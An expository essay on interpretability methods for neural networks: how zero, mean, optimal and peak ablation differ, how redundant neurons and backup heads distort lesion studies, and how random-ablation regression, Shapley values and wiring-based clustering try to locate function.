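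Some networks do have such dominant neurons. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false, and measured how strongly each model favoured the correct answer. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for between 52.7% and 56.6% of this preference. The researchers measured this share by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from a matching statement that had the opposite answer.

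Even so, this is a discovery about a single neuron. In the next training run, its counterpart will probably be grouped with 19 unrelated neurons, and any match between the two groups will be due to this neuron and its counterpart.

The other favourable case is a layer whose neurons are arranged by function, as in language models trained to have neighbouring units respond similarly. Adjacent neurons then tend to have similar effects, and their averages keep more than 4.5% of the variation.

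### Why random groups match across training runs

In the imaginary layer from earlier, 100 neurons push the steering left by one unit and 100 push it right by one unit. A second imaginary layer also has 200 neurons, but 25 push left by two units, 25 push right by two units, and 150 do nothing. Although every neuron affects the steering in the first layer and only a quarter do in the second, the effects in both layers average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.

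If we divide each layer into random groups of 20 neurons, the two layers' group effects are nearly impossible to tell apart, with a standard deviation of 4.3 units in both. A clustering algorithm would put groups from the two layers in the same clusters, although neither layer has any regions. The sum of many randomly chosen effects depends mostly on their average and spread, and hardly at all on which neurons do what.

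With several images and outputs, the same holds for whole profiles if the two networks' neurons have similar average effects and those effects vary together in similar ways. Two training runs with the same recipe and task could easily meet these conditions. A match between their arbitrary groups would then be evidence that the layers contain a similar mixture of neurons. That may be useful to know, but it would not show where any function is located.

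Part of the similarity follows from arithmetic. The ten groups of a partition contain every neuron once, so with a linear readout their effects add up to −(y(x) − c), and the average group effect is a tenth of that. Two controllers with equal output biases that steer the same way on the same images must therefore have the same average profile, even if they work differently inside. Normalising each run separately may remove this shared part, depending on the method.

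### Zero or the average?

So far, removing a neuron has meant setting its activation to zero. ReLU activations are never negative, so every neuron that is active for at least one image has a positive average activation. Setting the neuron to zero removes this average along with its response to the particular image. Here is a neuron with an outgoing weight of 2.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
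|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Change in output, zero ablation | −18 | −20 | −22 | −20 | −20 |
| Change in output, mean ablation | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, the neuron seems to have a strong function because it raises the output by about 20 for any image. Mean ablation removes that constant and leaves only the part of the effect that depends on the image. For a group, the constant is −Σ aⱼh̄ⱼ, where h̄ⱼ is the average activation of neuron j. It is zero only if the neurons' average contributions cancel.

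The constant is a poor guide to function, because networks that behave identically can have different constants. If we raise this neuron's bias by 5 and lower the output's bias by 10, the network still gives the same output for all four images. Zero ablation now changes that output by −28, −30, −32 and −30, while the effect of mean ablation does not change.

The one-way shifts in the robot study could be constants of this kind. With a linear readout, mean ablation cannot produce such a shift, because the changes it makes to the output average to zero over the images used to compute the mean. Mean ablation would have been the better way to test whether some group matters more for left-turning wires.

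For a linear readout there is also a formal reason to prefer the average. Replacing the activation h by a constant r changes the output by a(r − h), and the mean squared change is

a² [Var(h) + (h̄ − r)²],

which is smallest when r = h̄. For the neuron in the table it is 2 under mean ablation and 402 under zero ablation, and the extra 400 comes entirely from the constant.

### Other replacement values

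The average may be a bad replacement when further layers follow the one under study, as they do in most networks. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes information about the input, which they call deletion, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing causes later layers to respond as if to a different input, or to something that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, their "optimal ablation" uses the constant that least damages the network's predictions, which an algorithm finds by trial and adjustment. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a random choice among constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. With a linear readout and squared error, the mean is an optimal constant.

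Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary gives something to one of two people named earlier and the model has to supply the name. They removed each of the model's 156 components in turn. These were feed-forward blocks and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The average damage was 0.0584 with zero ablation, 0.0559 with activations from a random other input ("resampling"), 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did. By this account, much of what zero ablation measures in such a model is damage caused by the zero itself.

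The choice of replacement value also affected which components looked important. The reference ranking came from replacing each component's activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found it significantly more damaging in convolutional networks that classify small photographs. A possible explanation is that a ReLU unit may output zero for most inputs and a large value for a few, so it seldom outputs a value near its mean.

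Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed using the most common activation instead, and called this "peak ablation". They removed randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10%, with three random selections. With half of the attention neurons removed, four models had the following accuracy:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
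|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| Mistral 7B (text) | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| RoBERTa Large (text) | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT (images) | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

The peak has a small advantage in the three text models. With 90% of the neurons turned off, it still did best in OPT and Mistral. In RoBERTa, zero did best, at 11.2% against 6.4% for the peak. The constants differ little because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. In the image model, Pochinkov and colleagues attribute almost all of the loss to which neurons were randomly selected.

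Work from 2026 has not settled on one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with the mean. On a factual recall task in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found mean ablation less disruptive than zero ablation, but the same group of components, out of 24, ranked first under both. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) instead kept only the components that supposedly produce a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled activations. The rate is higher with zeros partly because they also remove components that counteracted the prediction.

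*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a language model's weights and found little difference between replacing them with zero and replacing them with their overall average. This doesn't justify setting a neuron's activations to zero, because the average of many positive and negative weights is itself close to zero, while the average of a neuron's activations may not be.

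Ahmad and colleagues put the replacement values on a common scale by comparing two inputs that call for opposite answers. The neuron's own activation is a dose of +1, its activation for the opposite input is −1, and the midpoint, which supports neither answer, is 0. Setting a neuron's activation to zero, which is meant to silence it, can instead push towards the wrong answer. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −2, which is further in the direction of "false" than its activation for the false statement.

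### Redundant neurons in different groups

Using a different replacement value does not help when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose the output is max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons, and both activations are 1 for some image and 0 otherwise. Removing either neuron leaves the output for that image at max(0, 1) = 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Removing a group therefore reveals the neurons' function if the group contains both, but if they are in different groups, neither group seems to have anything to do with the image.

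In a random partition of 200 neurons into ten equal groups, two interchangeable neurons share a group with probability 19/199, or 9.5%. In about nine partitions in ten, removing any single group therefore leaves at least one of them in place and doesn't reveal their shared function. With three interchangeable neurons, the chance that one group contains them all is below 1%.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on within the set. In the max example, both single effects are 0 and the interaction is a drop of 1. A layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, and if it is split into ten equal groups, only 1,900 of those pairs fall within a group. Removing the groups one at a time therefore doesn't measure the interactions of the other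 18,000 pairs.

Something similar could happen even in the controller's last step, since its steering outputs must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose two groups each contribute 2 to the sum before the final function, for a total of 4, and the function cuts off everything above 1. With either group off, the sum is 2 and the output is still 1. With both off, the output is 0.

Training with dropout can add redundancy. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, and that it needs only enough copies for the fraction that dropout removes. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, then removed progressively larger random sets of units. Accuracy on the training images hardly fell until the fraction removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had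 memorised random labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on correct labels held up much better. The removals in the robot study were well within the range that dropout protects against, so the study may have missed functions that a larger removal would expose.

Li and Janson note that training with dropout makes zero ablation a fairer measure of deletion, because later layers learn that a zero can mean "no information". They also warn that dropout adds redundancy, which makes functions harder to localise. In the controller, the constant shift would remain even with dropout, because a weighted sum cannot learn to treat zeros specially.

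### Compensation in later layers

The function max(a, b) also shows how a later layer can seem to repair damage. For activations that are never negative, it equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a network can compute it with one extra neuron in the next layer. When a and b are both 1, the extra neuron's activation is 0. Removing b raises it to 1, which exactly makes up for the loss. This happens because the extra neuron already had a weight of −1 on b before the ablation, although an observer might say that a backup has switched on.

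The best-known example of such backups is in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. Three attention heads contribute most to supplying the correct name, but Gong and colleagues report that removing all three lowers the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads, known from earlier work, make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

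To find the backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and measured how much each other head's effect grew. Ranking heads by this growth placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 60% when ranking them by the damage from removing each one alone and 50% for guessing. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main three in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed those sets instead, ranking by growth placed a true backup higher 40% of the time, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

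Researchers disagree about whether backups lie dormant. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of the dominant neurons in their true-or-false task by degrees, instead of deleting it, and measured the effect on 81 later components. In 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the signal, moving in the opposite direction in 52 and the same direction in 16. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switches on only after a failure would not give a straight line. But the researchers had picked components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the lines hold only within the natural range of activations, so the result does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

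If every later component responds linearly, the effect of removing a group of neurons in one layer is the sum of their individual effects, even when compensation makes each one smaller. The effects stop adding up when a response is nonlinear, as with ReLU and max. Even Ahmad and colleagues saw some of this. In the models with two dominant neurons, weakening both slightly changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone.

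An experimenter can check for this by removing arbitrary groups two at a time. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so the check takes 45 more ablations per network. If the effects add, each pair's effect equals the sum of its two groups' effects. If a pair's effect differs from that sum, some function depends on neurons in both groups. Every pair of neurons in the layer lies within at least one pair of groups, so the check would detect the two neurons in the max example even if they were in different groups.

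## Can many different groupings recover what one grouping hides?

A single partition of a layer gives too few equations to recover each neuron's effect, but every different partition adds new ones. If the effects are additive, as they are with a linear readout, an experimenter can eventually solve for every neuron's effect by repeatedly regrouping the neurons at random, and the result no longer depends on one arbitrary grouping.

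### Four neurons, three partitions

Four neurons, P, Q, R and S, feed a linear readout, and we don't know how much each contributes to the output for a given image. An experimenter tries all three ways of splitting them into pairs, removing each pair in turn and recording how far the output falls.

| Partition | One pair | Drop | Other pair | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q | 3 | R, S | 3 |
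| 2 | P, R | 6 | Q, S | 0 |
| 3 | P, S | 7 | Q, R | −1 |

In partition 1, the layer appears to have two equally important halves, while in partition 2, one half accounts for the entire drop. Together, the partitions determine each neuron's contribution. The drops for the three pairs that contain P add up to 3 + 6 + 7 = 16. This sum counts P three times and the other neurons once each, so it equals the total for the whole layer plus twice P's contribution. The total is 3 + 3 = 6, so P contributes 5. Then Q contributes 3 − 5 = −2, R contributes 6 − 5 = 1, and S contributes 7 − 5 = 2.

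The experimenter can check this solution on a group that wasn't used to find it. Removing P, Q and R together should lower the output by 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. If it doesn't, the effects don't simply add, and the four numbers are at best approximations.

The six measurements in the table give only four independent equations, because the drops in each row must add up to 6. For the same reason, after the first partition of 200 neurons into ten groups, each further partition adds at most nine new equations. Solving for all 200 neurons therefore takes at least 23 partitions, or 230 ablations.

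If effects add exactly, groups are unnecessary, because removing the neurons one at a time would give the same answers with 200 ablations. Groups are useful when effects don't add, because a neuron's effect then depends on which other neurons are off, and removing one neuron at a time only measures its effect with all the others on.

The experimenter also ends up with an effect for each neuron rather than for each group, and has not yet shown that any of the neurons form a region.

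### Regression on random ablations

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) do this for large networks, one input at a time, and call it component attribution. A component can be a neuron, a convolutional filter or some other small set of weights.

1. Draw a random set of components, always the same share of the total (5%, say).
2. Ablate the set by setting its weights to zero, and run the network on the input.
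3. Record the output. For a classifier, this is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, then fit the linear model

   output ≈ b + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ,

   where zⱼ is 1 if component j was on and 0 if it was off. The fit chooses the constant b and the weights wⱼ that make the squared errors as small as possible.
5. Draw new random sets, and compare the model's predictions with what the network actually does.

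The weight wⱼ estimates how much component j adds to the output for that input. The last step is the same check as removing P, Q and R. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs measures how nearly the effects add, so the method doesn't assume that they do.

| Network and task | Components | Random ablations | Share off | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
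| ResNet-50, large photographs | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that the sums account for about 42% of the variation in the outputs. The rest comes from interactions and from errors in the weights. When Shah and colleagues added up the effects of removing each ResNet-50 filter alone, the correlation was only 0.34, which accounts for about 12%. A small fully connected network, the one most similar to the robot's layer, reached 0.85.

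The method also needs less data than the table suggests. For ResNet-50, a fifth of the ablations (20,000) still gave better predictions than single removals, which take 22,720 ablations, one for each filter. But 20,000 ablations give only 20,000 equations, too few to determine 22,720 weights, so a model can predict the effect of removing random sets fairly well and still be wrong about individual filters.

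A stricter test is to remove only a few components, chosen by their weights. Shah and colleagues compared the weights for ten photographs of chain-link fences with those for 50 other photographs, and chose eight filters that mattered mainly for the fences. Removing the eight cut accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact, so the weights evidently carry some information about individual filters.

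This would have been easy to do for the robot controller, because ablating a trained network on stored images doesn't require running the robot. Testing 2,000 random ablations on each of 24 images would take 48,000 runs of a small network, and the results could be used to estimate a separate effect profile for each of the 200 neurons.

### How redundancy shows up in the weights

Take the earlier example of two interchangeable neurons, where the output is max(a, b) and both activations are 1. Suppose that each draw switches every neuron off with probability α. With a on, the output is always 1. With a off, it is 1 unless b happens to be off too, so its average is 1 − α. The fitted weight for a is the difference between these averages,

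1 − (1 − α) = α.

The weight is 0.1 if the draws switch off 10% of the neurons and 0.5 if they switch off half. Regression detects the shared function that single removals miss, but very little of it when α is low. With three interchangeable neurons, the weight is α², or 0.01 when the draws switch off 10% of the neurons.

The weights therefore depend on how many neurons the experimenter switches off at once. In ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues found that weights fitted with 5% of the filters off better predicted the effects of small removals, while weights fitted with 10% off better predicted the effects of large ones.

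### The Shapley value

One way to avoid choosing a fraction is to average over all of them. The Shapley value does this, although the economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for another purpose, sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are neurons. Start with every neuron off and switch them on one at a time in some order. Note how much the performance changes when neuron i's turn comes, and average this over all n! possible orders:

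φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)], summed over the orders.

S is the set of neurons that come before i in the order, and V(S) is the network's performance with only those neurons on. In the max example, whichever neuron comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. With a linear readout, a neuron adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is its own effect.

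If each neuron switches on at a random time between 0 and 1, the neurons switch on in a random order. When neuron i switches on at time t, each of the others is already on with probability t. Since t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average over orders covers every fraction. For the max example, this is the average of α from 0 to 1, which is again 0.5.

The neurons' Shapley values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every neuron off. A neuron that never makes a difference gets zero, and two neurons interchangeable in every combination get the same value. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) prove in *Neuron Shapley* that this is the only way to divide performance among neurons that has these properties and also adds up across performance measures.

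The neurons in a layer of 200 can be ordered in about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ ways, which is too many to try, so researchers average over a random sample of orders. Even a thousand orders would take 200,000 ablations.

Recent work on language models keeps the calculation small in other ways. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) has only three players, the query, key and value channels of a single attention head, so there are eight combinations to measure. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) covers all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, but approximates the calculation using pairs. On 500 maths problems, the most important heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of the model's 22.

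Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, with accuracy as the performance measure. To save computation, they stopped following an order once accuracy had collapsed, and they used most of their samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. The computation still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Removing the ten highest-ranked filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These drops were measured on images that weren't used for the ranking, so the result isn't an artefact of selection.

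Shapley values can also be negative. In a network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that most reduced accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and race. Removing them raised accuracy on the faces of black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

### A small network in which single lesions mislead

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network small enough to trace by hand, with 19 neurons and 51 connections. The network plays the arcade game Space Invaders and scores 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. The researchers first removed each neuron and each connection one at a time. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, involving about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

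In the single lesions, removing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single cut. Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first and attributed its importance to the loop. It also gave a large negative value to neuron 0's input from neuron −4, a connection that could be cut alone without harm.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the agent freezes.

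| Loop | Input from neuron −4 | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | plays |
| off | on | freezes |
| on | off | plays |
| off | off | plays |

Removing the whole neuron cuts both connections, as in the last row, which is why it did no harm.

If playing scores 1 and freezing scores 0, the input connection has a Shapley value of −0.5, because switching it on first takes the score from 1 to 0 and switching it on after the loop changes nothing. The loop connection has a value of 0.5, because switching it on first changes nothing and switching it on after the input takes the score from 0 to 1.

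Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, but I think the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the agent can do without it. The mistake would be to infer that nothing important happens there. The input's Shapley value of −0.5 is also odd, because it comes entirely from networks without the loop, and the intact network has the loop. Single lesions are the right test of which neurons the agent needs, but the Shapley values were more useful for understanding how the agent works, since they pointed to the two connections that explain the puzzle.

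A single value per neuron still doesn't show how neurons depend on one another. If the output were min(a, b) instead of max(a, b), the network would need both neurons instead of either one, yet each would again have a Shapley value of 0.5. Fakhar and Hilgetag separate such cases by treating a pair as one player and subtracting each member's value with the other off from the pair's value. For max this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a sign of redundancy, and for min it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, a sign that the two work together. The loop and the input from neuron −4 had the strongest positive interaction in the network. To cover all 1,275 pairs of the 51 connections, however, the researchers had to cut the number of orders from 1,000 to 100, and ResNet-50's filters form 258 million pairs.

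### Random parcellations of the brain

In brain research, the players are often whole regions. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, from 2025, computes Shapley values for 150 areas from an atlas, plus one player for the rest of the brain. Shapley values for regions depend on where the borders are. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares the problem to an orchestra. Each violinist has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, but the string section as a whole matters a lot.

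Brain scans consist of small cubes called voxels. Because brains differ in shape, the same voxel doesn't hold quite the same tissue in two people, so researchers often average over larger parcels. In *Randomized parcellation based inference*, Da Mota, Fritsch and colleagues (2014) dealt with the parcels' arbitrary borders by drawing them many different ways.

Hoyos-Idrobo, Varoquaux and Thirion (2017), in *Towards a Faster Randomized Parcellation Based Inference*, describe the method step by step. It resamples the data many times (100 in their experiments) and divides the brain into parcels afresh each time. It then tests every parcel for the effect of interest, and each voxel scores a point whenever its parcel passes:

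K(v) = Σ θ(v, C), summed over the parcellations C,

where θ is 1 if voxel v's parcel passed in C and 0 otherwise. A permutation test then establishes how high a score could get by chance.

Da Mota and colleagues report that this method is more sensitive and more reproducible than the standard ones. They used it to find an association between a variant near the gene COMT and activity in the left thalamus. But it is slow. On one dataset, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues needed 81 minutes to run it, compared with about three minutes to test the voxels separately. A faster way of drawing the parcels halved the method's running time.

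The method suits a brain better than it suits the robot's layer. The algorithm builds each parcel by joining neighbouring voxels that behave alike, so the parcels aren't arbitrary like neurons 1 to 20, and an active patch tends to stay together from one parcellation to the next. The robot's layer has no such patches because it is fully connected.

Averaging can still work there in principle. Let neuron j have effect eⱼ and let the effects of the whole layer add up to T. Over many random partitions into groups of 20, the groups that contain neuron j have an average effect of

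eⱼ + (19/199)(T − eⱼ),

from which we can recover eⱼ. But the other 19 neurons add a lot of noise. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1, getting the standard error for each neuron down to 0.2 takes more than 500 partitions, or over 5,000 ablations. Solving the equations takes 23 partitions if the effects add exactly, so regression makes much better use of the same measurements.

### How many neurons to switch off at once

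Removing more of a network reveals more redundancy, but what remains works less like the original. When Shah and colleagues removed 15% of the filters from their ResNets, accuracy fell considerably.

Shapley values have this problem because half of the networks they average over have most of their neurons off. In Inception-v3, removing a random tenth of the filters was enough to wreck performance. Further removals change almost nothing, so nearly all of a filter's Shapley value comes from networks with at least 90% of the filters on. Shapley values therefore probably reveal little more about duplicate filters than regression with 5% or 10% of the filters off.

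Halving activations instead of deleting them can help. When Shah and colleagues tried this in ResNet-18, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%, and the resulting weights also predicted the effects of full ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives each ablated neuron the activation it has on an alternative input, to keep activations within their normal range. This lowered accuracy more than using zeros or averages did, because it steers the model towards a wrong answer. Also, if half the neurons take their activations from one input and half from another, the combination may be one that no single input would produce.

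The robot controller is a convenient case because it was trained with dropout, so randomly removing 40 of its 200 neurons would be close to its training conditions. Many versions of dropout also scale up the remaining activations, which the experimenter would have to copy. In 2,000 random removals, any two neurons would be off together nearly 80 times, or about 4% of the time. That is enough to test whether a particular pair is redundant, but 2,000 removals are far too few to estimate interactions for all 19,900 pairs.

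## Do groups chosen by wiring or activity show more shared function than random ones?

To show that some neurons belong together, an experimenter must group them by some criterion and compare that group with random ones. The obvious criteria are correlated activations and strong connections between the neurons.

### Clusters in the wiring

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, treats a network as a graph, in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a line between two points. The strength of the line is the absolute value of the weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering then looks for a division of the neurons that makes this sum small:

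Σ (strength of the connections leaving cluster i) / (total strength of all connections to neurons in cluster i)

The best division would take too long to find, so the algorithm approximates it. Filan found that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions.

A network is structurally modular if its wiring divides cleanly into parts, and functionally modular if those parts do different jobs. Structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity. Béna and Goodman's *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares the two in a hand-crafted example. Three measures of functional specialisation rose with structural modularity, but a network with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity.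 Only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured that they specialised.

Networks that compute the same function can also have different wiring. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input. But in the graph, the neuron now has connections of strength 10 to the previous layer and 0.1 to the next, so a clustering algorithm might put it in a different cluster. Filan notes that this rescaling can make a network easier to cluster without making it more modular, so he kept the weights at a standard size when he trained networks to be clusterable.

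### Nineteen random groups for every cluster

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters matter to what a network does. They clustered neurons in image classifiers by their weights or by the correlations between their activations, either across the whole network or one layer at a time. When a cluster spanned several layers, they treated its neurons in each layer as a separate group.

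For each group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They removed each of the 20 groups in turn and measured how far accuracy fell. If the real group did the most damage, its percentile p was 0.025, the middle of the top twentieth. If it did the least, p was 0.975. They then combined the percentiles of all n groups in a network into what they call the Fisher statistic:

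F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

A group that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum, and one that ranks last adds 0.03. If all 20 ranks are equally likely, F averages 0.98, so higher values mean that unusually many groups rank near the top.

The second summary, the effect measure, is the average over groups of

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the damage from removing the real group and μ is the average damage from its 19 random groups. It is 0 for a group that does no damage, 1 for a group that does as much as the average random group, and close to 2 for a group that does far more.

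The table shows results for clusters based on weights across the whole network. "Class gap" is the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across image classes, so a large gap means the damage fell on particular classes.

| Network and images | Damage: F | Damage: effect | Class gap: F | Class gap: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 0.790 |
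| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 0.407 |
| ResNet-18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | 0.957 |

For overall damage, F was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method that Hod and colleagues tested, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven. In VGG-16, F is well above chance and the effect is 1.205, which is what a group would score if it did about one and a half times as much damage as a random group. In the VGG trained on small photographs, F is also well above chance, but the effect is 0.682, which corresponds to only about half the damage of a random group.

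Both can be true if a minority of the clusters are very important. Suppose four of a network's ten clusters do three times as much damage as the average random group and rank first, while the other six do a tenth as much as that average and rank last. Then F is (4 × 3.69 + 6 × 0.03)/10 = 1.49, and the effect measure is (4 × 1.5 + 6 × 0.18)/10 = 0.71. This clustering would be useful to a researcher looking for important groups, although a cluster picked from it at random would probably be unimportant.

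The effect measure also makes clusters look less important than they are, because it counts a shortfall in damage more heavily than an equal excess. Suppose that half of all random groups do no damage and the other half do twice the average. Clusters no different from these groups would score 0 half the time and 2 × 2/(2 + 1) = 1.33 the other half, for an average of 0.67 instead of 1. So despite the 0.682, the typical cluster may be as important as a random group. An effect measure above 1, as in VGG-16, is more convincing because this bias lowers the measure.

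The number of clusters did not matter much. In the VGG for small photographs, F for damage was 1.85 with eight clusters, 1.63 with twelve and 1.50 with sixteen.

### Do the neurons in a cluster share a function?

Removing a cluster can damage a network more than removing random groups, even if the cluster's neurons share no function. Clustering by weights might group neurons that have large weights but matter for different reasons. Random groups of the same size would usually contain fewer such neurons, so removing them would do less damage. A fairer control would use random groups whose neurons cause as much damage when removed one at a time as the cluster's neurons do.

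Hod and colleagues used the class gap to test more directly for shared function. In most cases, the damage from a cluster was no more class-specific than that from random groups, and in VGG-16 it was less class-specific. The main exceptions were the two sets of weight clusters in the VGG for small photographs, where F was 2.12 and 1.27, but the effect measure was still below 1.

They also used an algorithm to create the image that most strongly excites each group. If a single image can excite every neuron in a group, the neurons probably respond to related things. In the two largest VGG networks, weight clusters beat random groups on this test, with F between 1.72 and 2.23. This is good evidence because the clustering used no activations. Clusters based on activations reached 2.34 and 2.67 in the VGG for small photographs, but we would expect one image to excite all the neurons in such a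 cluster, because they were grouped for being active together.

A smaller experiment suggests how neurons can share a function even if removing them doesn't damage particular classes more than others. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images of two digits side by side to give the last digit of their sum. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. Each answer depends on both digits, so removing the neurons that respond to the left digit should lower accuracy on all ten answers. The class gap would therefore not reveal that these neurons do the same job.

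### What drives a neuron and what it drives

Some clusters respond to the same images but don't affect particular classes, so whether their neurons share a function depends on what "shared function" means. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes two meanings. Two neurons are similar *upstream* if the same inputs drive them, and *downstream* if they drive the output in the same way.

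One of their upstream measures is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations over K inputs:

Uᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

One of their downstream measures compares how small changes in the two activations would change each output yₘ:

Dᵢⱼ = |Σₖ Σₘ (∂yₘ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₘ/∂hⱼ)| / K

The derivatives depend on the input xₖ in general, but with a linear readout they are just the outgoing weights.

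Grouping neurons by wiring can produce different groups than grouping them by activity. Suppose each of four neurons in a steering network has an activation of 0 or 1 and connects to one output with a weight of 1.

| Neuron | Active for | Output it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left turns | Sideways movement |
| 2 | Left turns | Rotation |
| 3 | Bright images | Sideways movement |
| 4 | Bright images | Rotation |

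We test them on four images: a left and a right turn, each in a bright and a dim version. Neurons 1 and 2 have an upstream similarity of 1/3 and a downstream similarity of 0. Neurons 1 and 3 have an upstream similarity of 0 and a downstream similarity of 1. Upstream clustering therefore gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while downstream clustering gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

Ablation measures each neuron's downstream effects. Removing neuron 1 lowers sideways movement on the two left turns, and removing neuron 3 lowers it on the two bright images, so their effect profiles differ in two of eight numbers. Removing neuron 2 changes rotation instead, so its profile differs from neuron 1's in four numbers. K-means on these profiles would group neuron 1 with neuron 3, although neurons 1 and 2 are active for exactly the same images.

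Lange and colleagues tested how often this happens in real networks. They trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, on handwritten digits and discarded 21 with poor accuracy. In the remaining 249, they compared eight similarity measures, four upstream and four downstream. For each measure, they looked for the clustering with the highest modularity score, which is the share of all similarity that falls within clusters minus the share expected by chance.

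Measures of the same kind usually grouped neurons in similar ways. Upstream and downstream measures produced groupings that were much less alike, even in the same layer of the same network. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give similar results.

They also clustered 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was present in these too, so that part can't be evidence of anything the networks learned. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training brought the upstream and downstream clusters slightly closer together but left most of the gap.

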